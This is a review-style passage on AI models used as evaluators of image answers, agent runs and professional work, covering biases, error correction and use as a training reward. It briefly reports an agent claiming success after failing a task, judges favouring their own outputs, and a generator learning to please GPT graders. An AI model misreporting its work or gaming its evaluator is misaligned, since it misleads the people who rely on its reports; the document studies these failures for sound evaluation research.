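| Guessing | 50% | about 10% | 25% |

The low figures for getting every criterion right are less alarming given that each prompt has about 3.3 criteria. An evaluator that is right 69.7% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, would get them all right on about 30% of prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini does slightly better than that, and on reasoning problems it gets every criterion right for 53.2% of prompts.

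The conflict column is more revealing, because an evaluator that picks an overall winner and names it the winner on every criterion would score zero. R1-Reward and LLaVA-Critic both score below guessing. UnifiedReward, another trained evaluator, names different winners on only 16.5% of the prompts with a conflict. Xiong, Ge and colleagues attribute these results to training on overall preferences, with too few kinds of prompt. Training made the evaluators based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B better at judging whether an answer refers to what the image shows. But LLaVA-Critic's accuracy on hallucinations was 29.8%, down from 43.1% for the model it started from. Developers can write new criteria into a generative evaluator's prompt, but these results give them little reason to assume that the evaluator will apply each one separately.

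Judging one answer as right or wrong seems to be easier. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MM-CRITIC* on 4,471 answers, of which o4-mini judged 90% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 78%. They also had GPT-4.1 score the models' written critiques. It tended to give longer critiques higher scores, so a preference for length can distort the evaluation of evaluators too.

### Verdicts that barely depend on the image

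Removing the image is a simple way to test whether an evaluator uses it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. Across two benchmarks, the image never added more than about four points, and on one of them two models did slightly better without it.

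This could be partly harmless, since rambling or self-contradiction is visible in the text. But Zou and colleagues also found that the evaluators favour answers that add more explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply, which they call informativeness bias. In one case, the question is what a park is called. One answer is that the image doesn't show the name, and the other is an invented name with the claim that it is inscribed on a bench. The evaluator prefers the invented name, although the same model correctly replies that the name can't be determined when asked directly.

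To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without the image. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people prefer the more informative answer − accuracy when they prefer the less informative one

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the bias was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. These figures and GPT-4o's overall accuracy imply that it was right about 85% of the time when the more informative answer was better, and about 26% of the time when it was worse. A decent overall accuracy can therefore hide very poor judgment on pairs where the less informative answer is better. When the two kinds of pair were equally common, the evaluators' accuracy fell to around 55%.

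When Zou and colleagues equalized the lengths of the answers, GPT-4o's bias fell only to 44.6 points, so the bias isn't just a preference for length. But the measure may somewhat overstate how much evaluators neglect the image, because people can prefer a less informative answer for reasons other than a visual error.

### Misreading the image, or reading it and not using it

An evaluator that accepts a false claim about an image may have missed the relevant detail, or may have perceived it but not used it in its judgment. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi et al., June 2026) separates these two causes and defines perceptual judgment bias as the failure to penalize answers that contradict the image.

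Researchers started with correct answers and had a model change a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning plausible. For example, an answer that correctly described a train with four cars might be changed to say six. An evaluator then compared the two versions. If it failed to prefer the correct one, the researchers looked at its reply to a direct question about the image. A wrong reply meant that the evaluator had misread the image. A correct reply meant that it had relied on the answer's description despite reading the image correctly, which the researchers call response anchoring.

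| Evaluator | Correct verdicts | Errors from misreading | Errors from anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The third evaluator is Flex-Judge after training on altered answers like these. Anchoring causes more than half of the other two evaluators' errors, so better vision alone would leave many errors uncorrected. The split is approximate because a correct reply to the direct question can be a lucky guess. It also comes from small models, and the proportions could differ for larger ones.

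When Park and colleagues damaged both the reasoning and the visual detail, the untrained evaluators were right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy dropped by over ten points when only the visual detail was wrong, so the evaluators seem to notice bad reasoning more reliably than bad descriptions. This may also explain why visual mistakes are easier to catch in M-JudgeBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro prefers the clean solution over one with an inserted visual mistake 99.2% of the time. The altered solutions keep their correct final answer, so evaluators may notice a misreading because it clashes with the rest of the text.

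### When a low score is a false alarm

Another test edits the image. Suppose an answer wrongly gives the toy train six cars, and someone adds two cars to the picture. The answer is now true, so an evaluator that uses the image should change its verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban define a grounding score on this basis:

grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

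An evaluator scores 0 if it never looks at the image, but also if it looks and fails to detect the extra cars. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound and argue that a low score can't distinguish the two cases.

They propose a second test that leaves the image alone. The evaluator scores a correct line of reasoning and a version with one false visual claim, and the detection rate is how often the correct one scores higher. If both texts are equally plausible, an evaluator that ignores the image can't be right more than half the time. Assuming that the verdict depends on the image only through the one detail in question, the two tests together show how much harder the edited detail is to read:

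loss of reading accuracy after the edit = detection rate − grounding score − share of verdicts that change after re-encoding

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most recent of the nine evaluators tested, had an average detection rate of 0.87 and an average grounding score of 0.70. About 0.03 of the gap between them came from sensitivity to re-encoding and 0.14 from edits that the model read less well.

Across the nine evaluators and four datasets, the detection rate was above 50% in 27 of 36 combinations. In six of these, the grounding score was below 0.20, but it would have been wrong to conclude from that score that the evaluator ignored the image. In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false claim in all 22 science-question examples but had a grounding score of zero.

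The objection is convincing against the claim that these evaluators don't look at the image at all, but it is a much weaker defense of their judgment. Park and colleagues altered the answers but not the images, so their comparison resembles the detection test that Khanbayov and Kurban recommend. GPT-4o's average detection rate was also only 0.65. If the main problem were that the edits were hard to see, larger edits to charts should have changed more verdicts, but they did not reliably do so.

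Khanbayov and Kurban give a reason to distrust tests that remove the image. The four commercial models changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was replaced with one that didn't match.

Neither score predicted how well an evaluator would choose among several answers. On chart questions, evaluators chose a visually wrong answer in anywhere from 11% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 71% (Llama-3.2-Vision). A developer who wants to use an evaluator to select answers would have to test it on that task.

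### The same evidence in a different layout

An evaluator's verdict should depend on the facts, not on how they are presented. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated grid world where a character opens doors, avoids hazards and collects objects. The evaluator sees frames from a run, either combined into one storyboard or as separate images, and decides whether the run succeeded. Each successful run is paired with another in which the simulator changes something and the same actions lead to failure.

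| Evaluator | Both runs judged correctly, storyboard | Both runs judged correctly, separate images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% |

GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both layouts every time, but only because it labeled nearly every run a failure. So consistency means little unless the evaluator is also accurate.

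The size of the layout effect is uncertain. Most of the scores are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests only about 18 pairs of runs per model. The prompts and other conditions also differed somewhat between the layouts. Across ten models, the average score rose from 16% with storyboards to 34% with separate images, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

A separate experiment with 98 pairs of runs gives firmer evidence about the cause of errors. GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 47% of pairs when it worked from images, and in 77% when it received the exact state of the grid as text. So reading the image was a large part of its difficulty, but it still misjudged at least one run in nearly a quarter of pairs when it had the exact state.

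### Making the evaluator check the image

BIRCH, a remedy proposed by Zou and colleagues, needs no training. The evaluator first writes a corrected answer by removing the candidates' claims that the image doesn't support and fixing mistakes. It then compares both candidates with this corrected answer, which is as detailed as they are, so it can check their extra details as well. BIRCH reduced informativeness bias by up to 17% and improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. It can help an evaluator that reads the image correctly but doesn't use that information when judging, but an evaluator that misreads the image will repeat its mistake in the corrected answer.

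MJ1 makes similar checks part of every judgment. Models pay less attention to an image as their own output gets longer, and a score usually comes at the end. Kumar and colleagues therefore have the evaluator work in a fixed order:

1. Describe the images.
2. List the claims in each answer.
3. Check each claim against the descriptions.
4. Compare the answers on the criteria for the task.
5. Give each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

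With this prompt alone, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited pictures and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so the second gain could easily be due to chance.

Training also targeted position bias, which is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. During training, the model had chosen the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was equally likely to be better. Kumar and colleagues swapped the two answers, along with the model's notes about them, and had it redo only the last two steps. If its preference moved with the answer, it earned a consistency reward:

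reward = format (0 to 0.2) + correct verdict (0 or 1) + consistent verdict (0 or 1)

After this change, the model chose the two positions almost equally often. But a wrong verdict that holds when the positions are swapped earns 1.2 points, as much as a correct verdict that doesn't hold. The consistency term therefore discourages position bias but doesn't directly reward correctness. R1-Reward gives its bonus only when the verdict is correct.

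To check whether the method depends on the image, Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model real images, images from other examples, or a grey square. Accuracy fell close to chance with the wrong image or the grey square. This looks very different from Zou and colleagues' result, but half of the tests involved edited pictures, where the images are themselves the answers.

Training raised MJ1's average on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 58.5% to 77.0%. Its lead of 0.7 points over Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error, and Gemini is ahead on reasoning about images, the part most like judging written answers. Still, MJ1 uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so the result is impressive for so little compute. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking the image, because Kumar and colleagues tested the fixed order separately only on the untrained model. The gain could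 also come from the 70,000 training examples, 50,000 of which were about generated or edited pictures.

Park and colleagues trained an evaluator directly on visual errors. Each of their roughly 3,000 examples has a correct answer, a version with a wrong visual detail, and a version in which the reasoning is wrong too. The evaluator ranks all three and earns 1 point for the right order, 2/3 if two neighbours are swapped, 1/3 if the order is further off, and nothing if it is reversed. This teaches the evaluator that a visual error makes an answer worse even when the reasoning looks fine. Anchoring errors fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and misreadings from 9.4% to 6.7%.

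The training improved general judging much less. In a comparison with 10,000 training examples per version, the model agreed with human preferences (excluding ties) 62.3% of the time before training, 64.1% after training on ordinary preference pairs, and 64.8% after training on graded visual errors. Training on ordinary pairs would therefore have produced most of the improvement. The larger gain was on altered answers made in the same way as the training data, and natural mistakes may be harder to catch.

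### Panels of evaluators

If single evaluators are unreliable, several can vote, which works well when they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one text follows from another, using questions that had each been answered by 100 people. The panel was barely better than its best member, and sometimes worse.

A standard formula from survey statistics explains this result. If n evaluators have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then:

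effective number of independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine evaluators were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between evaluators. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent votes. Reducing the correlation would therefore help a lot, whereas adding more models of the same kind would be almost useless.

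Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantial overlap in their errors, even between models with different designs and developers. Averaging cancels the mistakes that models make separately, but a mistake they all share shifts the average without causing any disagreement that would alert the user. A shared vision encoder can also cause such mistakes on questions about images.

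Panels have nevertheless helped with images. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a panel of judges that marks the hallucinated parts of answers about images. Marking a passage when at least two judges flagged it gave the best results on two of three measures in all four languages, ahead of every individual judge. Adding probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, brought no overall improvement because their errors were too similar to those of the existing judges.

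In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025), panels of vision-language models chose among answers their own members had written. The panels beat the average single model at each of four sizes. This is easier than beating the best member, which the nine-model text panel mostly failed to do. A developer considering a panel should therefore compare it with the best single evaluator available, and shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as proof that the members saw the image correctly.

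## Grading work that people used to grade

The first use that Xiong and colleagues proposed for a trained evaluator was to spare people the work of assessing complex tasks, which can be very expensive. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet, specialists in the relevant occupation judge the results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that an expert needed over an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. They collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, so testing one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work.

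Before an evaluator takes over this work, it should agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and it should do so on the kind of work it will grade. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal problems, the model judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, although the highest and lowest human grades for the same answer were typically 24 points apart. But in a statistical test against individual reviewers, the judge GPT-5.4-mini qualified as a replacement only on answers written by people. It failed on answers from language models, the kind an evaluator of AI systems would grade. There were too few reviewers to establish this difference firmly.

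### Agreeing with GPT-4o and agreeing with people

Xiong and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic in three main ways. They compared its scores with GPT-4o's on 14,174 answers that 13 models gave on seven benchmarks. They compared its preferences with people's on 2,000 pairs of answers from WildVision Arena, a site where people compare models. They also tested it on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a collection of about 17,000 examples from 14 benchmarks, on which people had scored, compared or ranked six models' answers.

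| Evaluator | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | Accuracy on human preferences, without ties | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before evaluator training | 0.364 | 64.0% | 0.151 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 72.2% | 0.314 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, before evaluator training | 0.634 | 70.8% | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 73.6% | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | – | 73.4% | 0.439 |

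The first column mostly measures how well LLaVA-Critic learned to copy its teacher, GPT-4o, on the kinds of grading it had practised. A high correlation means that a developer who was paying to run these benchmarks with GPT-4o can switch to a free model. That is useful, but it doesn't save any human work, because a model was already doing the grading.

Agreement with GPT-4o is also weak evidence of agreement with people, because GPT-4o's own correlation with human scores is only 0.439. If LLaVA-Critic's departures from GPT-4o were unrelated to human opinion, its correlation with people would be its correlation with GPT-4o multiplied by GPT-4o's correlation with people (0.754 × 0.439), or about 0.33. The actual figure for the 72B model is slightly higher, at 0.393, though the comparison is rough because the two correlations come from different examples. Even at 0.393, a straight-line prediction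 from LLaVA-Critic's scores would account for only about 15% (0.393²) of the variation in people's scores.

The preference results are better. On 2,000 pairs, with ties excluded, LLaVA-Critic-72B agreed with people 73.6% of the time and GPT-4o 73.4%, a difference too small to matter. With ties counted, GPT-4o is slightly ahead, at 61.7% to 60.5%. Evaluator training added 8.2 points for the small model but only 2.8 for the large one, which already agreed with people fairly often. On the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge, LLaVA-Critic-72B was right 71.5% of the time without ties, although its single scores on that benchmark correlated only weakly with people's.

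### Why ranking models is easier than grading answers

An evaluator that is unreliable on single answers can still be used to find out which model is better, which is all that many people who run benchmarks want to know. Xiong and colleagues used the WildVision verdicts to rank the models that had written the answers. LLaVA-Critic-72B's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.779 with the human ranking, which means that it put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as people did. When it compared individual answers, it agreed with people on 73.6% of pairs.

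Random errors average out when an evaluator grades many answers. Suppose an evaluator's scores on a ten-point scale have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one answer is a point better than another, the evaluator will rank the two correctly only about 64% of the time. But if it grades 100 answers from each of two models, the error in each model's average score has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. If one model's answers are a point better on average, the evaluator will almost always rank the models correctly. This may be why even the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-72B partly reproduced GPT-4o's ranking of models.

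However, averaging doesn't remove an error that favours one model. If an evaluator overrates long answers and one model writes longer ones, grading a thousand more answers will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Slides, spreadsheets and drawings

The answers in LLaVA-Critic's tests were mostly short pieces of text about a picture. GDPval is much closer to the work people are paid for. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with icons for the microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers, and the monitors numbered counterclockwise. A grader has to look at the finished page to tell whether it is right.

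For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It compares a model's work with a human expert's and gives a verdict of 1 if the model's is better, 0 if the expert's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured its agreement with human graders as follows:

agreement = average of (1 − |human verdict − automatic verdict|)

A tie therefore gets half credit against either clear verdict. The automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Flipping a coin between 0 and 1 would score 50% on this measure, so the grader's improvement over chance is about three-quarters of a second expert's. That is a good result for work this varied, but the experts themselves often disagree about which piece of work is better.

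Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't handle them. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python code, and struggles with sounds other than speech. Missing fonts can also change how a document displays when it is graded. More seriously, the grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, and the researchers cite earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's. The grader is therefore least reliable for the models that developers most want to measure, and OpenAI still recommends human experts.

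Close agreement can also hide a consistent bias. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a model judge graded answers to business cases. It agreed with human graders nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but its scores were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. The human graders called 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, but they had already seen those scores, and accepting a grade is easier than arriving at the same one independently. The model's scores correlated only moderately with the human ones, at 0.54.

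### Benchmarks without human graders

By late 2026, some benchmarks that followed GDPval no longer used experts for routine grading. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses model judges to compare two models' work on OpenAI's public tasks, with the models' identities hidden. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026. The comparisons produce Elo ratings, which follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 10 of every 11 comparisons between them.

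Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1856. A ten-point gap means the judges would prefer Claude's work about 51% of the time, and each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the two are effectively tied. These margins don't show whether the judges all share a preference.

A newer benchmark, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the benchmark combines two kinds of grading. For each task, judges check a list of pass-or-fail requirements. They also compare two models' submissions, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce favouritism towards any one company's models. Each comparison is decided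 by one randomly chosen judge rather than by a vote, which spreads any favouritism across the results, but each verdict is only as reliable as one judge's.

The judges checking the requirements also don't receive the source files. Their instructions are to accept any specific, well-formed citation, so an invented figure with a plausible citation could pass. Artificial Analysis addresses this problem in another benchmark, which covers legal work. Its grading includes a check against the source documents, and a serious fabrication reduces the task's score to zero.

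*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys had ranked answers of three quality levels. A model judge came closer to the attorneys' ranking when it compared answers in pairs than when it scored them against a list of requirements. The review still recommends written requirements as the default because they let people audit a grade. A student who loses marks, for example, can see which requirement the answer missed.

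### Judging an agent from its screenshots

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate websites and other software for a user. To grade one, an evaluator decides whether the agent finished its task based on its trajectory, a record of its actions that usually includes screenshots. The most important measures of such an evaluator are precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepts.

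*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 model judges on 1,302 runs by four agents, which experts had labelled. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. Its recall was 83.1%. Two experts who labelled the same runs agreed 89.3% of the time.

The benchmarks' own checking programs made the opposite mistake. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognized only 55.9% of successes. One program expected the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar problem with desktop tasks. Its human audit found no failures among the runs the checking programs accepted, but about 35 successes among those they rejected. In one of these, the agent had named a picture "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the list of permitted names.

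These errors can change which agent looks better. The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks that Lù and colleagues used.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic methods scored Qwen2.5-VL higher. The GPT-4o judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points but Llama 3.3 by only 5. Because the error varies so much between agents, more test runs would not correct it.

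Part of the problem is that judges rely on what agents write about their own work. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Giving judges more information didn't reliably help. A judge based on GPT-4o mini was slightly more precise with only a screenshot of the final page than with the screenshot and a text description of the page's structure.

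WebJudge, from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, avoids the agent's final answer altogether. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements of the task, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. It describes every screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, those screenshots and the list of actions.

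Xue and colleagues tested this on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 real websites. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs by six agents, compared with 78.7% for the method from WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. The success rates WebJudge gave the agents differed from the human ones by 3.8 points on average. Its advantage was clear on long runs, where WebVoyager's method overloads the model with screenshots, and methods that look only at the last screenshot miss what happened earlier.

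A later test was much less favourable. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on 106 runs by another agent, Fara-7B, on Online-Mind2Web tasks. The last column is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy | Kappa |
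|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's method, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 48% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 64% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 74% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 88% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues' own system, writes its list of requirements before it receives any information about the run, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement separately and checks for harmful extras, such as a warranty the user never asked for. Its kappa of 0.58 is about the same as the 0.53 to 0.57 between human labellers, so Rosset and colleagues can fairly claim that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, at least on this small set. But it rejects almost a third of successful runs.

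WebJudge's agreement fell from 85.7% to 64%, perhaps because of the different agent, stricter rules about what counts as success, or both. Whatever the cause, an agreement figure from one study doesn't reliably predict how a judge will do in the next.

### Correcting a biased success rate

A grader's error rates determine how far it distorts a success rate. *VeriCUA* (2026) includes tests of an ordinary vision-language judge on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The judge accepted 75% of successful runs and about 28% of failed ones. If s is an agent's true success rate, the judge will report:

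measured rate = 0.75s + 0.28(1 − s)

For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, this gives a score of 0.15 + 0.224, or 37.4%. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets 56.2%. The judge almost doubles the weaker agent's score and narrows the gap between the two agents from 40 points to 19.

With known error rates, anyone can reverse the calculation:

s = (measured rate − 0.28) / (0.75 − 0.28) = 0.094 / 0.47 = 20%

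This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new agent, and the WebArena results show that it may not. A safer approach is to have people grade some of the new agent's own runs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on this sample:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − human rate on the small sample)

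Suppose the judge grades 1,000 runs by the weaker agent and reports a success rate of 37.4%. People and the judge then both grade another 100 runs, chosen at random. In a typical sample, people count 20 successes. The judge accepts 15 of these and 22 of the 80 failures, for a total of 37. The judge's rate is therefore 17 points too high, and the corrected rate is 37.4 − 17, or 20.4%.

The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't make a poor judge useful. By the paper's variance formula, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The 100 human grades alone would give a margin of about 8 points, so ignoring the judge would be better here. A judge that accepts 88% of successes and 8% of failures, close to VeriCUA's own results on phone tasks, would reduce the margin to about 6 points. People would have to grade about 150 runs to get the same precision without a judge,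 so even a good judge saves only about a third of the human grading in this example, if the aim is an unbiased success rate.

The correction can also raise the success rate. *StructAgent* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with human labels on 150 web runs. The judge accepted 7 failures and rejected 14 successes, so it was wrong on 14% of runs. Because the two kinds of error partly cancelled, the success rate it reported was only 4.7 points too low. A researcher would add 4.7 points to the judge's rate on a larger set of similar runs.

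Small audits also leave a lot of uncertainty about how accurate a model judge is. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people agreed with the judge on 87 of 100 runs, and the 95% interval for its true accuracy was 79.0% to 92.2%. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), most evaluations that use a model judge don't report such intervals.

### Where people are still needed

People have to supply the sample of human grades, and a new sample whenever the agent or the kind of task changes much. They can also grade the cases that are hardest for an evaluator. VeriCUA inspects the application before giving a verdict, and it can decline to give one. On phone tasks it gave a verdict in 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those, which would leave people to grade the remaining 18%.

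Someone also has to decide what counts as success. If a user asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and the agent books it through another, reasonable people can disagree about whether it did the job, and a more accurate evaluator would not settle the disagreement. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful and judged 8 of them failures under their own rules.

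Human graders make mistakes that an evaluator can help find. After Rosset and colleagues showed their labellers the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the labellers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute the changes to failures the labellers had missed, though some labellers may have deferred to a confident explanation. It makes sense to have people grade first without the evaluator's reasoning, then review the disagreements.

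The case for human graders is strongest where a grade has serious consequences or where the person being graded might try to trick the evaluator. RAND, a research organization, warns that model judges can disagree with experts in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields. *SoK* reports that no model judge that grades against written requirements is yet robust to manipulation, and proposes tests that such a judge should pass before it grades law exams for credit.

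## Evaluators as the source of reward in reinforcement learning

If developers use an evaluator's verdicts as a reward, rather than only to grade a finished model, its mistakes change the model as well as distort its score, because training makes highly rated answers more common. Xiong and colleagues tested a simple version of this, using LLaVA-Critic to pick out better and worse answers for another model to learn from.

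### From verdicts to preference pairs

The model they wanted to improve was LLaVA-OneVision, from which they had also trained LLaVA-Critic. The questions about images came from the LLaVA-RLHF collection. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The generator writes five answers to each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. LLaVA-Critic compares every answer with every other one in both orders, which takes 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons.
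3. A program adds up the verdicts on each answer and keeps only the best and the worst of the five.
4. The generator trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The updated generator then wrote five new answers to each question, and the process started again, for three rounds in all.

The total for answer i in the third step is:

rᵢ = Σ aₖᵢ − Σ aᵢₗ

Here aₖᵢ is the score of answer i when second, after answer k, and aᵢₗ is the score of answer l when second, after answer i. Suppose the score is 1 if the second answer wins and 0 if it loses. An answer that wins all eight of its comparisons gets 4 − 0 = 4, and one that loses them all gets 0 − 4 = −4. An evaluator that always picked the first answer would give every answer 0 − 0 = 0, so a pure position bias cancels out.

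DPO uses the same kind of loss that trains a scalar reward model. In place of a score, it uses the change in each answer's probability since the start of training:

L = −ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

The better answer is y⁺ and the worse one is y⁻. π is the probability the generator now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave that answer at the start of training. These probabilities are equal at first, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to 0.63 once the better answer has become twice as probable and the worse one half as probable.

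If all five descriptions of a toy train give the wrong number of cars, DPO still makes one of them more probable.

### How much the trained evaluator added

The table shows results for the 7B generator on five of the six benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues used.

| Evaluator that chose the pairs | WildVision-Bench | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LiveBench | Video captions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
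| None (before DPO) | 54.0 | 90.7 | 77.1 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
| Untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.6 | 98.6 | 84.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 64.1 | 97.5 | 83.1 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 67.3 | 100.3 | 84.5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

LLaVA-Critic produced a gain of 13.3 points on WildVision-Bench, and an evaluator with no training in judgment produced a gain of 12.6. On every benchmark in the table except video captions, the untrained evaluator achieved at least 82% of LLaVA-Critic's gain. One likely reason is that the task is easy. The evaluator only has to tell the best of five answers from the worst, and adding up 20 comparisons averages out many of its errors. Training mattered more for Skywork-VL Reward on visual mathematics, where an untrained evaluator produced less than half the gain.

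The scores also need caution because GPT models graded these benchmarks. LLaVA-Critic had learned to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts, and its training used the grading instructions of four of the six benchmarks. The generator may therefore have learned to produce answers that GPT models rate highly. After DPO, the 7B model scored above GPT-4V on three of the six benchmarks, which would be surprising if the scores measured general ability. The reward model trained on human preferences gave the best result on MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucinations.

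An experiment with an older generator, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, supports this concern. DPO with LLaVA-Critic raised its score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild from 63.4 to 73.5 but barely changed its scores on benchmarks with fixed answers. For example, MMBench went from 64.3 to 64.1 and MMStar from 33.3 to 34.2. The model apparently learned to write answers that the judges preferred without getting much better at reading images. RLAIF-V, a competing method, reduced hallucinations far more but lowered several of the fixed-answer scores.

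The larger generator, with 72 billion parameters, improved from 51.7 to 70.0 on WildVision-Bench with LLaVA-Critic as the source of reward, and to 65.2 with the reward model trained on human preferences. Xiong and colleagues list no result for an untrained evaluator at this size, so it is unknown how much LLaVA-Critic's training contributed.

The LLaVA-Critic paper also argues that using its model saves money, since three rounds of verdicts from GPT-4o would have cost about $690. That is a small sum for most companies, but the saving matters more in online reinforcement learning, where the evaluator has to score new answers throughout training.

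### Scoring answers during training

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes DPO as stable and requiring little compute, but limited by its fixed set of pairs, which doesn't adapt as the model changes. Xiong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting new answers in each round. Online methods collect them at every training step.

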